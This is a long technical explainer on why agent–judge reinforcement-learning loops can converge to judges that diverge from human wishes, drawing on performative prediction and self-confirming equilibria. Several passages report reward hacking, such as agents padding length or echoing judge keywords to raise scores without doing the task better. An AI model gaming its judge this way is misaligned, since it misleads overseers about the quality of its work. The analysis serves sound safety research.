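# Why a convergent agent–judge training loop need not reward what humans want

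## What is an agent–judge training loop, and what does it mean for one to converge?

In an agent–judge training loop, one AI model (the agent) produces outputs, a second model (the judge) scores them, and the agent learns to produce outputs that score higher. Developers often retrain the judge as well, on data that the agent's outputs have shaped. Each model then affects how the other learns, and it is not obvious in advance how the two will end up behaving.

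The method belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) for each result, and shifts towards actions that earn higher rewards. For some tasks an ordinary program can supply the reward, such as by running code against a set of tests. Nobody can write such a program for a helpful reply or a neatly folded cloth, and paying people to score millions of attempts costs too much. So developers use a judge, usually a language model that they either prompt to grade answers or train to predict which of two answers a person would choose. The trained kind is called a reward model.

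The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides it into three stages. First, developers fine-tune a language model on good examples. Next, people compare the model's answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, the language model trains against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting point. According to the textbook, teams in production rarely go through these stages only once, because they keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

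### One round, step by step

With small variations, a round of the full loop runs like this.

1. The agent receives a prompt x (a question, or a situation facing a robot) and generates an output y, often several per prompt. Its policy, written π_t at round t, is the rule that gives the probability of each output.
2. The judge, r_t, assigns each output a score r_t(x, y).
3. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Generating, scoring and adjusting repeat many times before the judge changes.
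4. People, or another model, label fresh outputs from the updated agent, most often by picking the better of two. A separate training run refits the judge to those labels, which gives r_{t+1}.

Refitting commonly uses the Bradley–Terry model, which converts the difference between two responses' scores into a probability of preference. The probability that y is preferred to y′ is 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y′) − r(x, y))). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%. Training adjusts the judge so that these probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Because the formula uses only score differences, adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the probabilities.

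None of the four steps contains the score that should drive the process, which is the human target r*, the scoring rule that would express what the relevant humans want. The judge is an estimate of r*, and that estimate can be wrong for ordinary reasons. For example, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) mentions an automatic check on whether a robot has grasped an object. The check can miss whatever its sensors do not register, and training can then reinforce the error.

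Researchers can't compute r*, so they usually measure a judge's distance from a substitute that they can compute. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human labellers, while the judges inside the loop had 70 or 160 million. The experiment therefore measures the gap between the judges and another model.

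Each round turns one judge into the next, so we can write r_{t+1} = T(r_t), where T is the update map. This notation leaves out random sampling, and it is strictly correct only if every round restarts the agent from the same initial model and fits the judge to new labels alone. Wolf and colleagues tried that arrangement, and also tried carrying over the previous agent and pooling the labels from all rounds. When the agent or labels carry over, T acts on the agent, the judge and the stored data together, but the ideas below still apply.

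### Frozen judges, human labels, machine labels

Loops differ most at the refitting step. Some skip it, leaving the judge frozen while the agent trains against it. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for the last phase of training a language model, works this way. It used an existing open reward model and no new human labels. The reward for each of the agent's answers was that model's score minus a penalty proportional to the answer's length. A checkpoint from this training run became the released model.

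A frozen judge needs no further training, but the agent keeps changing, so a judge trained on the starting model's outputs soon has to score outputs unlike any in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave this as the reason to keep gathering human labels on the current agent's outputs. In that design, the judge was trained once before reinforcement learning began and 19 more times during it.

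*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a larger loop of this human-labelled kind, built by the AI company Anthropic. The team trained the best agent it could, had crowdworkers compare that agent's answers, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, trained new judges and then new agents, and planned to repeat this indefinitely. To test whether the fresh labels helped, it trained two agents with identical settings and equal amounts of comparison data. One agent's judge had learned only from the original data, while the other's had learned from a mixture that included answers by later agents. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second agent, so refitting the judge had improved the agent, but their ratings still did not match what the judges predicted.

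How often to refit the judge depends on the budget. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared fitting the judge once, refitting it after every 400 batches of 64 prompts, and adjusting it after every batch. The best version adjusted the judge after every batch and also chose comparisons about which the judge was uncertain. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a fit-once run that used 200,000. A large reward model simulated the human choices here too, so the saving in real human labour is an extrapolation.

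The remaining kind of loop refits the judge to labels from a machine. In *RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), the labeller is a vision-language model, which takes in images as well as text. A person writes one sentence describing the goal, such as folding a cloth diagonally. The agent practises and stores camera images of the results. The vision-language model receives two images at a time, writes a comparison of how well each meets the goal, and then marks one as better or reports no difference, in which case the system discards the pair. The system refits a reward model to the accumulated labels and rescores all the stored experience, and the agent resumes practice. The vision-language model stays fixed throughout, but the smaller reward model, which scores the agent, changes because it trains on images from an agent whose behaviour keeps changing.

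*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for training simulated robots in which the judge is code. The language model GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions in Python, a separate agent trains on each, and GPT-4 then revises the best candidate using a text summary of how training went. The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. But Eureka picks the best candidate by a task score that comes with the simulator and that GPT-4 cannot alter. On the hand-manipulation tasks, this score records only success or failure. This outside signal, called an anchor, makes Eureka's loop much safer than one in which every score comes from a model inside the loop.

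*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed using one model as both agent and judge, when the usual practice was still to freeze the reward model. The work started from Llama 2 70B, an open language model, and a few thousand training examples derived from human-written answers and human rankings. The model wrote four answers to each new prompt, graded them on a five-point scale, and was then trained to prefer the highest-graded answer to the lowest. Since agent and judge share every parameter, updating the agent also updates the judge. Over three versions of the model, the judge's agreement with held-out human rankings rose from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%. The judge did improve when measured against human rankings, but only slightly, and three versions are too few to show where the process would end.

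More recent systems run longer. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to pose hard tasks, another to solve them and a judge to score the solutions. It refits the judge without human labels, using how each answer was produced to label which is better. For example, it labels the solver's answer as better than the task-setter's, and an answer assembled from subtasks as better than one written in a single attempt. Benchmark results improved through all ten iterations, whereas a version with a frozen judge levelled off after about three. Chu and colleagues also checked the labels against an outside model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the first iteration, it rated the assembled answer as better only 21.1% of the time, so by its judgments most labels of that type were wrong. Agreement later rose to between 70% and 80%.

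### Fixed points and contractions

People usually say that the loop has converged when the curves have gone flat. The underlying mathematical notion is a fixed point, a pair of agent and judge that one more round leaves unchanged. In terms of the update map, it is a judge r for which T(r) = r. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a survey of prediction models that influence the data they later train on, treats repeated retraining the same way. It calls the fixed points "performatively stable" and compares them to echo chambers.

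Proofs that a loop converges often show that its update is a contraction, meaning that each update multiplies the distance between any two starting points by at most a fixed factor q below 1. Under mild conditions, Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that there is exactly one fixed point and that every run approaches it, with the remaining distance multiplied by at most q each round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), for instance, proves this kind of convergence for one quantity that describes a self-grading model.

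A single line of arithmetic shows how much this delivers. Let the judge be one number, and let each round do

T(r) = 0.5r + c.

Each round halves the distance between any two values, so T is a contraction with q = 0.5. Solving r = 0.5r + c gives the fixed point, r = 2c. With c = 3, a run that starts at 0 moves to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6. A run that starts at 100 moves to 53, 29.5, 17.75 and so on, and also approaches 6.

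Suppose the human target is 10. The loop would need c = 5 to converge to it. With c = 3, the loop converges just as quickly and reliably, but to 6. Even a perfect judge, starting at 10, would get worse, moving to 8, 7, 6.5 and on towards 6. The proof of convergence used only the factor 0.5, so it holds for any value of c. The constant c stands for whatever each round feeds in regardless of the current judge, such as the labelling instructions or the habits of the model that does the labelling.

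### Three questions in one

"It converges" therefore combines three claims that need separate support: the loop settles, it can settle in only one place, and that place is close to r*.

A loop may never settle, even if it has a fixed point. For example, T(r) = 6 − r has a fixed point at 3, but a run that starts at 0 jumps to 6, returns to 0, and keeps alternating. Real loops can fail in less regular ways. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier algorithms that refit the judge continuously improved for a while and then collapsed. Their own method avoided this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

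A loop that converges can also have more than one possible endpoint. Let r be the weight a judge puts on length, positive if it favours longer answers and negative if it favours shorter ones, and let T(r) = 1.5r − 0.5r³ be the weight after one update. A judge that starts at 0.1 moves towards a weight of 1, while one that starts at −0.1 moves towards −1. Both runs converge, but a small difference in the starting weight leads them to opposite standards. A frozen judge is the extreme case, because its update is T(r) = r. Every judge is then a fixed point, and only the agent is left to converge.

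Training scores can be useless as a guide to closeness to r*. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained agents against several judges and then had a stronger model grade the results. All the agents ended up with nearly the highest possible reward from their own judge. Agents whose judge wrote out its reasoning before scoring also improved by the stronger model's grades. The other agents showed severe reward hacking, meaning they raised their scores without doing the task better. The training rewards looked alike in both cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a smaller instance from a self-improving agent, under the heading "Convergence to the judge, not the task". Echoing the judge's keywords raised the score more easily than improving precision did, and the optimisation moved towards echoing keywords although nothing in its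 earlier record suggested it would.

Suppose a judge adds points for every extra sentence, the agent can write at most 1,000 words per answer, and a labelling model also labels the longer of any two answers as better. The agent's answers grow each round until they reach the limit. After that, no change would raise the agent's score, and refitting the judge to the new labels leaves it unchanged. The loop has reached a fixed point at which the agent writes 1,000 words even for a reader who needed three sentences.

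Longer answers are over-represented among the preferred answers in human preference data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, and reward models learn to use length as a proxy for quality. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), by contrast, a frozen judge favoured short answers, and the researchers corrected its scores at four strengths. The agent's answers shrank by 35.2% with no correction and grew by 33.6% with the full correction. The researchers attributed both changes to the agent exploiting the reward, since length alone makes no answer more correct.

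The results in Self-Rewarding Language Models are harder to interpret. Yuan and colleagues report that the average answer length grew from 1,092 to 1,552 to 2,552 over the three versions, while win rates against other models rose. The later versions also did better in a small blind comparison graded by the researchers themselves, so some of the gain was probably real. But the researchers caution that length is known to correlate with estimated quality, and that the longer answers may account for part of the result.

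## Can retraining settle on the worst available outcome?

A training loop that misses the human target is not guaranteed to settle on a tolerable outcome. In performative prediction, the theory of models that shape their own training data, retraining can converge quickly from any starting point to the worst available model, even under the conditions that ensure convergence. The theory was developed for forecasts about people, such as credit scores, so it needs some adaptation before it applies to AI judges.

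### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) set out the framework in a paper that shares its main title, *Performative Prediction*, with the later survey. A model has parameters θ, the numbers that fix its predictions. Once a developer deploys the model, people react to it, so the data that come back have a distribution D(θ) that depends on the model. The function D is called the distribution map. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on a data point z. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

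PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θ).

The parameters appear twice in this formula, once in the loss and once in the data. Retraining optimizes them only in the loss. In each round the developer collects data from D(θ_t), treats them as fixed, and sets θ_{t+1} to the model with the lowest average loss on them. A performatively stable point is a fixed point of this procedure. A performative optimum is a model with the lowest performative risk.

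A small example, adapted from a biased coin in the same paper, shows how the two differ. Suppose a video site forecasts the probability p that a visitor will click on a video, and gives videos with higher forecasts better places on the page. Visitors then click with probability 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.5). If the site starts with a forecast of 50%, it observes a click rate of 70%. It retrains to 70%, observes 74%, and continues towards the stable point of 75%, where the forecast matches the click rate and the expected squared error is 0.1875. But a forecast of 83.3% has a lower error, 0.1833, even though visitors click only 76.7% of the time. The better placement makes visitors behave more alike and so easier to predict, which reduces the error by more than the exaggerated forecast adds.

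Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two routes to low risk learning and steering. Learning fits the current data better, while steering shifts the data to where low loss is easier to achieve. Retraining also shifts the data, but it selects each model as if the data would stay the same.

They also point out that stability is much easier to check than optimality. A developer can check stability by collecting data after deployment and testing whether any other model would have fit the data better. Checking optimality requires knowing how people would respond to models that nobody has deployed. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), another survey, makes a similar point by calling stability a property of a single model.

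### When retraining converges

The main convergence theorem uses three quantities.

- The sensitivity ε limits how strongly the model affects the data. Changing the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other.
- The curvature γ is a minimum for how sharply the loss bends upwards as θ changes. The loss must bend at least as sharply as the parabola (γ/2)θ².
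- The smoothness β limits how much the data affect the slope of the loss. Moving a data point by a distance d changes the slope with respect to θ by at most βd. The theorem puts the same limit on how fast the slope changes with θ.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable point from any start. If the deployed model changes by d, the data move by at most εd, so the slope of the loss changes by at most βεd. Because the loss has curvature of at least γ, its lowest point then moves by at most (εβ/γ)d. Retraining is therefore a contraction with q = εβ/γ when q is below 1.

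The paper also gives examples in which retraining fails to converge when any one of the conditions is missing. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that just above the threshold, finding even an approximately stable point by any method, not only retraining, can be as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own.

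The convergence theorem does not show whether the stable point is any good. Perdomo and colleagues proved a separate bound: every stable point lies within 2·L_z·ε/γ of every performative optimum, where L_z is the fastest rate at which the loss can change as a data point moves. If the model barely affects the data, ε is small and the two points must be close together. They conclude that where retraining converges, the resulting model "approximately minimizes the performative risk".

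### A loop that converges to the worst point

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed how little that bound can deliver. In their example, deploying θ places all the data at the single point z = εθ, and the loss is

ℓ(z; θ) = −βθz + (γ/2)θ².

Suppose β = γ = 1, ε = 0.75, and θ ranges from −10 to 10. The theorem applies because ε is below the convergence threshold γ/β = 1. For fixed z, the loss is lowest at θ = z. Under the current model, z = 0.75θ, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ converges to 0.

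To find the performative risk, substitute z = 0.75θ into the loss, which gives −0.75θ² + 0.5θ² = −0.25θ². Lower is better, so the best models are −10 and 10, with a risk of −25. The worst is 0, exactly where retraining ends up. A run that starts at the optimum, θ = 10, goes like this:

| Round | Model θ | Loss on its training data | Loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | −25 |
| 1 | 7.5 | −28.1 | −14.1 |
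| 2 | 5.63 | −15.8 | −7.9 |
| 3 | 4.22 | −8.9 | −4.4 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every retraining looks like an improvement when the developer makes it. On the data from the first deployment, keeping θ = 10 gives a loss of −25, while switching to 7.5 gives −28.1. But the switch also changes the data, so the loss after deployment is −14.1, worse than the original −25. The same thing happens each round, and the loss after deployment rises toward 0, the worst available outcome.

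The distance bound does not rule this out. The loss changes with z at a rate of at most 10, the largest allowed size of θ, so L_z = 10 and the bound is 2 × 10 × 0.75 / 1 = 15. The stable point is 0 and both optima are 10 away from it. No allowed model is farther away than that, so every allowed model satisfies the bound.

For other values of ε, the performative risk in this example is (0.5 − ε)θ², so the stable point is the best model when ε is below 0.5 and the worst when ε is above 0.5. In the general notation, the switch happens at γ/(2β), half the threshold for convergence. When ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, the theorem still guarantees that retraining converges, but it can converge to the worst available model.

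A developer watching only the convergence would have no warning. Retraining roughly halves θ each round and heads for 0 at both ε = 0.49 and ε = 0.51, but 0 is the best model at ε = 0.49 and the worst at ε = 0.51. The gap in risk between 0 and the best model is only 1 at ε = 0.51, but it reaches 25 at ε = 0.75 and approaches 50 as ε nears 1.

The halved threshold also matters beyond this example. Miller and colleagues found that the performative risk is convex (bowl-shaped) whenever ε is at most γ/(2β), provided that mixture dominance holds. Mixture dominance roughly means that deploying a blend of two models produces data no harder to fit than a pool of the data from both. A developer who measures the risk after each deployment can then lower it step by step until reaching the optimum. Zhao (2022), in *Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions*, found a threshold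 of the same form under weaker requirements on the loss, for cases where the optimum is itself stable.

Neither result means that retraining finds the optimum. In the video example, the risk is convex, but retraining still stops at 75% instead of 83.3%. Crossing the threshold does not always cause problems, because Miller and colleagues describe ways for data to respond that keep the risk convex however strong the feedback is.

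Ordinary squared error can produce the same result as the loss in their example, which may look contrived. Suppose placement on the page matters much more, so that visitors click with probability 0.5 + 0.9(p − 0.5) when the forecast is p. Each round of retraining then moves the forecast a tenth of the way to 50%, so it converges there. A 50% forecast is correct, since half the visitors click, and its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of p has expected squared error 0.25 − 0.8(p − 0.5)², so 50% is the worst forecast available, while 0% and 100% both have an error of 0.05.

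*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves a broader version of this. A model's predictions can match the outcomes in every group of people one might examine and still have a squared error at least as high as that of every alternative.

### How far weak feedback helps

The obvious objection is that all these failures need fairly strong feedback. If ε is small enough, the distance bound keeps the stable point close to the optimum. In the example from Miller and colleagues, setting ε to 0.1 lowers the bound from 15 to 2, and the two points in fact coincide.

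But the reply works only if ε is small compared with γ/L_z. The convergence condition compares ε with γ/β instead, so a loss can satisfy it comfortably and still have a very large L_z. The distance also has to be converted into a loss, and Perdomo and colleagues' bound for this grows with the rate at which the loss changes as θ moves.

The kind of feedback matters as well as its strength. In *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*, Kabra and Patel (2024) studied nearly the simplest possible responses. The model is a single number θ that tries to match the data, with loss ½(θ − z)². If deploying θ shifts only the average of the data, by μθ with μ between −1 and 1, then the stable point and the optimum are the same. If it also raises the standard deviation by σθ, retraining ends at a risk above the lowest possible risk by a fraction σ²/(1 − μ)² of that lowest risk.

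Suppose the data have mean 1 + μθ and standard deviation 1 + σθ, where θ is the model's prediction, and risk is half the mean squared error. Retraining sets θ to the current mean each round. With μ = σ = 0.5, it converges to θ = 2, where the standard deviation and the risk are both 2. The optimum is θ = 0, which misses the mean by 1 but keeps the standard deviation at 1, so the risk is 1. Retraining doubles the risk because it only matches the mean, although raising θ also increases the spread. If σ is 0.1 instead, the risk after retraining is 4% above the optimum.

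Kabra and Patel show that a penalty on large θ can move the fixed point onto the optimum in this setting. But the right size of penalty depends on how the data respond to the model, and they acknowledge that setting it requires good estimates of that response. They also show that with a fixed number of samples per round, retraining keeps fluctuating around the stable point even when only the average shifts.

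A further difficulty is that the feedback in agent–judge loops may be strong. Wolf and colleagues describe their own loop as performative prediction, where the model is the judge and its data are the outputs of an agent trained against it. They warn that a small change in the judge can produce a large change in the best policy, so in general no useful ε exists and the convergence theorem does not apply.

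Suppose an agent always gives the higher-scoring of two answers. If the judge scores them 1.00 and 1.01, the agent always gives the second, but lowering the second score by 0.02 makes it switch entirely to the first. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) analyses jumps like this and uses them to explain how RLHF can shift a model towards a style of answer that exploits human evaluators' biases.

The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model makes the jump less abrupt. With a penalty of strength λ, the same 0.02 change multiplies the odds of the second answer by exp(−0.02/λ). That factor is 0.82 when λ = 0.1. When λ = 0.001, it is about two billionths, so the agent has in effect switched answers completely. Whether the feedback counts as weak therefore depends partly on λ, which developers choose for other reasons.

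Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can converge even under strong feedback if part of what the model predicts does not depend on the model and training includes a suitable penalty. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, assume nothing about how the data respond. They study "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time becomes no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If a developer runs such an algorithm and then deploys one of its past models at random each time, the mixture is approximately stable, and gets closer to exactly stable the longer the algorithm runs.

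If a standard algorithm reaches a stable mixture however people respond, reaching one is little evidence that the response was benign. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest possible performative risk, and they leave open which conditions would make stable points optimal.

### Two gaps between a stable loop and human wishes

Everything so far takes the loss as given. Performative risk is by assumption the quantity that the developer wants to reduce, and the only complaint against a stable point is that another model would reduce it further. In an agent–judge loop, the loss may itself be wrong. That leaves two separate gaps:

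- The retraining gap lies between the stable point where the loop settles and the performative optimum for the loss in use.
- The target gap lies between the loss in use and the human target r*. It can make even a performative optimum a bad outcome for people.

The video site illustrates the target gap. With strong placement effects, forecasts of 0% and 100% have the same low squared error, but the first leads the site to hide the video and the second leads it to show the video to everyone. If the video is worth watching, visitors are much better off with the second. Perdomo notes that a developer can instead choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome, such as more clicks. The optimum would then promote the video whether or not it was worth watching.

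A judge trained to predict labellers' ratings of the agent's answers raises the same problem. Steering the agent towards answers that every labeller rates alike can reduce the judge's prediction loss, and uniformly mediocre answers reduce it as well as uniformly excellent ones. The agent can therefore be of little use even when the labels are honest and the predictions are accurate.

We can also treat the agent as the model and the negative of the judge's score as the loss. The performative optimum is then the agent that scores highest after the judge has been refitted to its outputs. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) analyse the loop this way in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*. Standard training treats the current judge as fixed and ignores how the agent's outputs will change the next one. Gauthier and colleagues show that this omits a term from the agent's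 training signal, so the loop can settle on a poor outcome even when the labels reflect people's true preferences.

The missing term raises or lowers the reward for each output according to how refitting the judge on that output would change the judge's scores. If the current judge overrates an answer, accurate labels will lower that answer's score at the next refit, so the term discourages the agent from exploiting the error. Adding an approximation of this term prevented the failure in simulations and in a test with Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model.

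The correction addresses the retraining gap, and it benefits people because the labels in this setup are accurate. If the labels came from another model with the same bias as the judge, refitting would leave the overrated answer's score unchanged, and the extra term would give the agent no reason to avoid that answer.

Closing the retraining gap can do harm when the target gap is large. In the example from Miller and colleagues, retraining ends at θ = 0, the worst point according to the stated loss. But if the people affected actually wanted θ to be near 0, that outcome would suit them, and a developer who minimized the stated loss would move the system to −10 or 10, the points farthest from what they wanted.

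## How can a judge stay wrong when every check it gets comes out right?

Refitting the judge to accurate human labels lowers the score of an answer it overrates. But the agent avoids an answer the judge underrates, so people never label it and there is no evidence for raising its score. The loop can then settle on a judge that agrees with people about every answer they label but is badly wrong about an answer they would have preferred.

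### Beliefs that are right wherever anyone tests them

Game theory calls this situation a self-confirming equilibrium. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) defines it as an outcome in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that actually happens in play. Beliefs about situations that never arise can be wrong, and the players can repeat the game forever without seeing anything that contradicts them. A Nash equilibrium is stricter because the beliefs must also be right about situations that never arise.

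A commuter who believes the back road is slow takes the main road every day. She predicts the main road's travel time accurately, but she can't learn from driving it that the back road is ten minutes faster.

In an agent–judge loop, the judge's scores correspond to the beliefs and the agent's policy corresponds to the strategy. A fixed point is self-confirming if the agent gives the answers that the judge scores highest and those scores are correct.

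Suppose people value three answers to a prompt, A, B and C, at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2. The judge scores them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, so it is wrong only about B. An agent that always gives the highest-scoring answer gives A. People honestly rate A at 0.6, which matches the judge's score, so refitting changes nothing. The judge's measured error is zero in every round, but the agent keeps giving an answer worth 0.3 less than B.

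The loop corrects overestimates but leaves underestimates in place. If the judge had scored C at 0.95 instead, the agent would have given C, and the next labels would have lowered its score to 0.2, removing the error in one round.

Labelling the current agent's outputs, as *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* did, helps with answers the agent has started to give, but it hasn't started to give B. The labels in this example are human, honest and fresh, but they lack coverage, meaning that some answers have no realistic chance of appearing in the labelled data.

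A real judge is a neural network, so a label on one answer also shifts its scores for similar answers. Labels on A could therefore raise B's score by luck or lower it further, and those labels alone don't determine which.

### How often the agent tries B

Language models rarely give the same answer every time. A softmax agent gives each answer with probability proportional to exp(score/temperature), so it favors the top-scoring answer more strongly at lower temperatures. At a temperature of 0.05, the odds of B against A are exp(−0.3/0.05), or about 0.0025, so the agent gives B about once in 400 answers. The loop is then not strictly at a fixed point, because the agent eventually gives B.

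How long that takes depends heavily on the temperature. The agent gives B once in 21 answers at a temperature of 0.1, and once in 3.3 million at 0.02. At 0.05, a batch of 1,000 labelled answers has an 8% chance of containing no B. The judge also looks very accurate in the meantime, because B is so rare. Its error on B is 0.6, but at 0.05 its root-mean-square error over the agent's answers is only 0.03.

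With direct ratings, one label on B could be enough to correct the judge. But most loops collect comparisons, and comparing A with A reveals nothing about B. If people compare two answers drawn from this agent, only about one in 200 pairs will contain both A and B. If we treat the values as Bradley–Terry scores, people prefer B in only 57% of those pairs. Collecting 41 comparisons of A with B would take about 8,300 pairs, and there would still be a one-in-six chance that most of the 41 favoured A.

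Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) proved in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that waiting for such accidents can take exponentially long. They studied online direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the agent on preference comparisons without a separate judge. In each round the current agent produces two answers, an honest labeller picks one, and the agent trains on all the comparisons so far, with a penalty of strength λ for drifting from the starting model. For any λ below about 0.087, there is a starting model with just two possible answers for which every agent in the first ½·exp(1/(8λ)) rounds can fall at least 1/8 short of the best achievable score, counting the penalty. The probability of this does not shrink as λ does. The number of rounds is 259 at λ = 0.02 and about 134,000 at λ = 0.01.

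This is a worst case, in which the starting model hardly ever gives the better answer. The problem does not arise if the starting model gives that answer fairly often.

But training can make the best answer rare. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses an agent that starts with twice as much probability on a second-best answer as on the best one, and the rest spread over worthless answers. The rewards are exact, so the judge makes no mistakes. The agent learns by REINFORCE, a standard method that makes answers more likely according to the reward they earn. As the worthless answers lose probability, the second-best answer pulls further ahead of the best one because it started ahead. Average reward rises at every step of this phase, while the probability of the best answer falls to the order of exp(−1/(4√ε)), where ε is how close to the best possible reward the agent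 is meant to get. For ε = 0.0001, that expression is about one in 70 billion. With exact updates, the agent has to go through this phase before it can come within ε and stay there. An agent that learns from a few thousand sampled answers would almost certainly never draw the best one on the way.

### What deliberate exploration buys and costs

The obvious remedy is to make the agent try answers the judge does not favour. Suppose the agent gives the top-scoring answer 95% of the time and otherwise picks one of the three at random. It then gives B once in 60 answers on average. A random answer is worth 0.57 on average, against 0.6 for A, so picking at random 5% of the time reduces the value by about 0.0017 per answer, or 0.1 over 60 answers. Once a label corrects B's score, the agent switches to B and gains nearly 0.3 on every later answer.

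After that, exploration loses more value because each random answer replaces one worth 0.9. The average loss is about 0.017 per answer for as long as the random picks continue, so it makes sense to explore less once the scores are well tested. Some of the random answers are also C, which might be harmless or might be dangerous advice. A developer can limit that harm by showing exploratory answers only to paid labellers.

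Random picks work here because there are only three answers. A language model can produce more answers than anyone could label, and nearly all random text is worthless. Researchers therefore direct the exploration, usually by adding a bonus to the scores of answers that people have barely labeled. In the example, suppose every untested answer gets a bonus of 0.5. B then scores 0.8 and C scores 0.7. The agent tries B, people rate it 0.9, and the agent stays with B because C scores lower even with its bonus. The agent finds the best answer in one attempt and never gives the worst. But with a bonus of 0.2, B would score 0.5, below A, and the loop would stay stuck. The bonus has to be larger than the gap between A's score and the score the judge mistakenly gives B.

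Xie and colleagues add a bonus of this kind to online DPO by changing one line of the training objective. The new term lowers the probability of answers that the starting model typically gives, which pushes the agent towards less familiar ones. They prove that the method efficiently finds a near-optimal agent even when the starting model has poor coverage, provided the problem is not too hard to explore. In a preliminary experiment, it matched versions of DPO without the bonus with much less preference data. In related work, Asghari and colleagues trained an estimate of the judge's uncertainty alongside its scores and used it to guide their choice of comparisons.

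Setting the bonus well is harder than in the three-answer example, because the developer needs to know which answers the judge has learned too little about. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that many existing bonuses depend on averages over the agent's own answers, which are hard to estimate reliably when past comparisons cover little of the response space. Its method computes the bonus from the history of comparisons instead.

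### When the judge cannot express the truth

Exploration fixes the loop only if the judge can score B correctly once it has the labels. If the judge cannot tell B from C, perhaps because it relies on features they share, such as length and format, it has to give them the same score. When random exploration produces B and C equally often, the score that best fits the labels is 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. That is below A's score of 0.6, so the agent keeps giving A no matter how many labels people supply.

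*Berk–Nash Equilibrium* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2016) generalizes self-confirming equilibrium to cover learners like this. Each player acts optimally given the belief that best fits the data among those the player considers possible. The truth need not be among them. "Best fit" means the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much worse a model's probabilities predict the data than the true probabilities would.

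The data depend on what the agent does, so the judge's best fit does too. If the agent already gave B almost every time, with 5% random exploration, labels on B would dominate the shared score and bring it to about 0.89. The agent would then have no reason to change. The same judge, with the same features and honest labellers, can therefore keep the agent on either A or B.

In their survey *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, Esponda and Pouzo (2026) prove that if a learner who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule settles on one action, then under mild conditions that action is a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A learner that settles down has therefore found the best fit available to it, but that fit may still be wrong.

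One of their examples is an overconfident worker. In an illustrative version, output is (ability + effort) × return, plus noise. The worker's ability is 1 and the true return is 2, but the worker is certain of having ability 2 and learns only about the return. Effort a costs a²/2, so the worker chooses effort equal to the believed return. Learning settles when both are 1.41. The worker then expects an output of (2 + 1.41) × 1.41 = 4.83, which matches the true average of (1 + 1.41) × 2 = 4.83. The forecast is exactly right because the errors about ability and return cancel, which happens only at this level of effort. The worker still puts in too little effort, since the best level is 2.

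A wrong model can also prevent the learner from settling at all. In another of their examples, a seller chooses between prices of 2 and 10, using a model of demand that excludes the true demand. The low price earns more than three times as much as the high one, but sales at either price make the other look better, so the seller keeps switching.

Errors of this kind are often easier to detect than purely self-confirming ones. When the judge scores B and C at 0.55, its average error on them is zero, but each score is 0.35 away from its label, so a developer who inspects individual answers would notice. In the worker's case, evidence of the error would appear only if the worker tried a different level of effort.

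### A fixed point where the judge ranks nothing

A reward model typically scores each answer from a set of computed features, so answers with the same features get the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) shows that richer features reduce the loss from scoring different answers alike. However, they can increase another loss, because they expose more disagreements among labellers that no single scale can express. Developers usually train the features and the scores together, and the paper shows that repeating this training does not guarantee a good balance between the two losses. In its ten-round simulation on synthetic preferences, the judge's total excess loss increased over the rounds.

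They also examine where such a loop can stop. In their model, each round reweights the latest policy by the reward:

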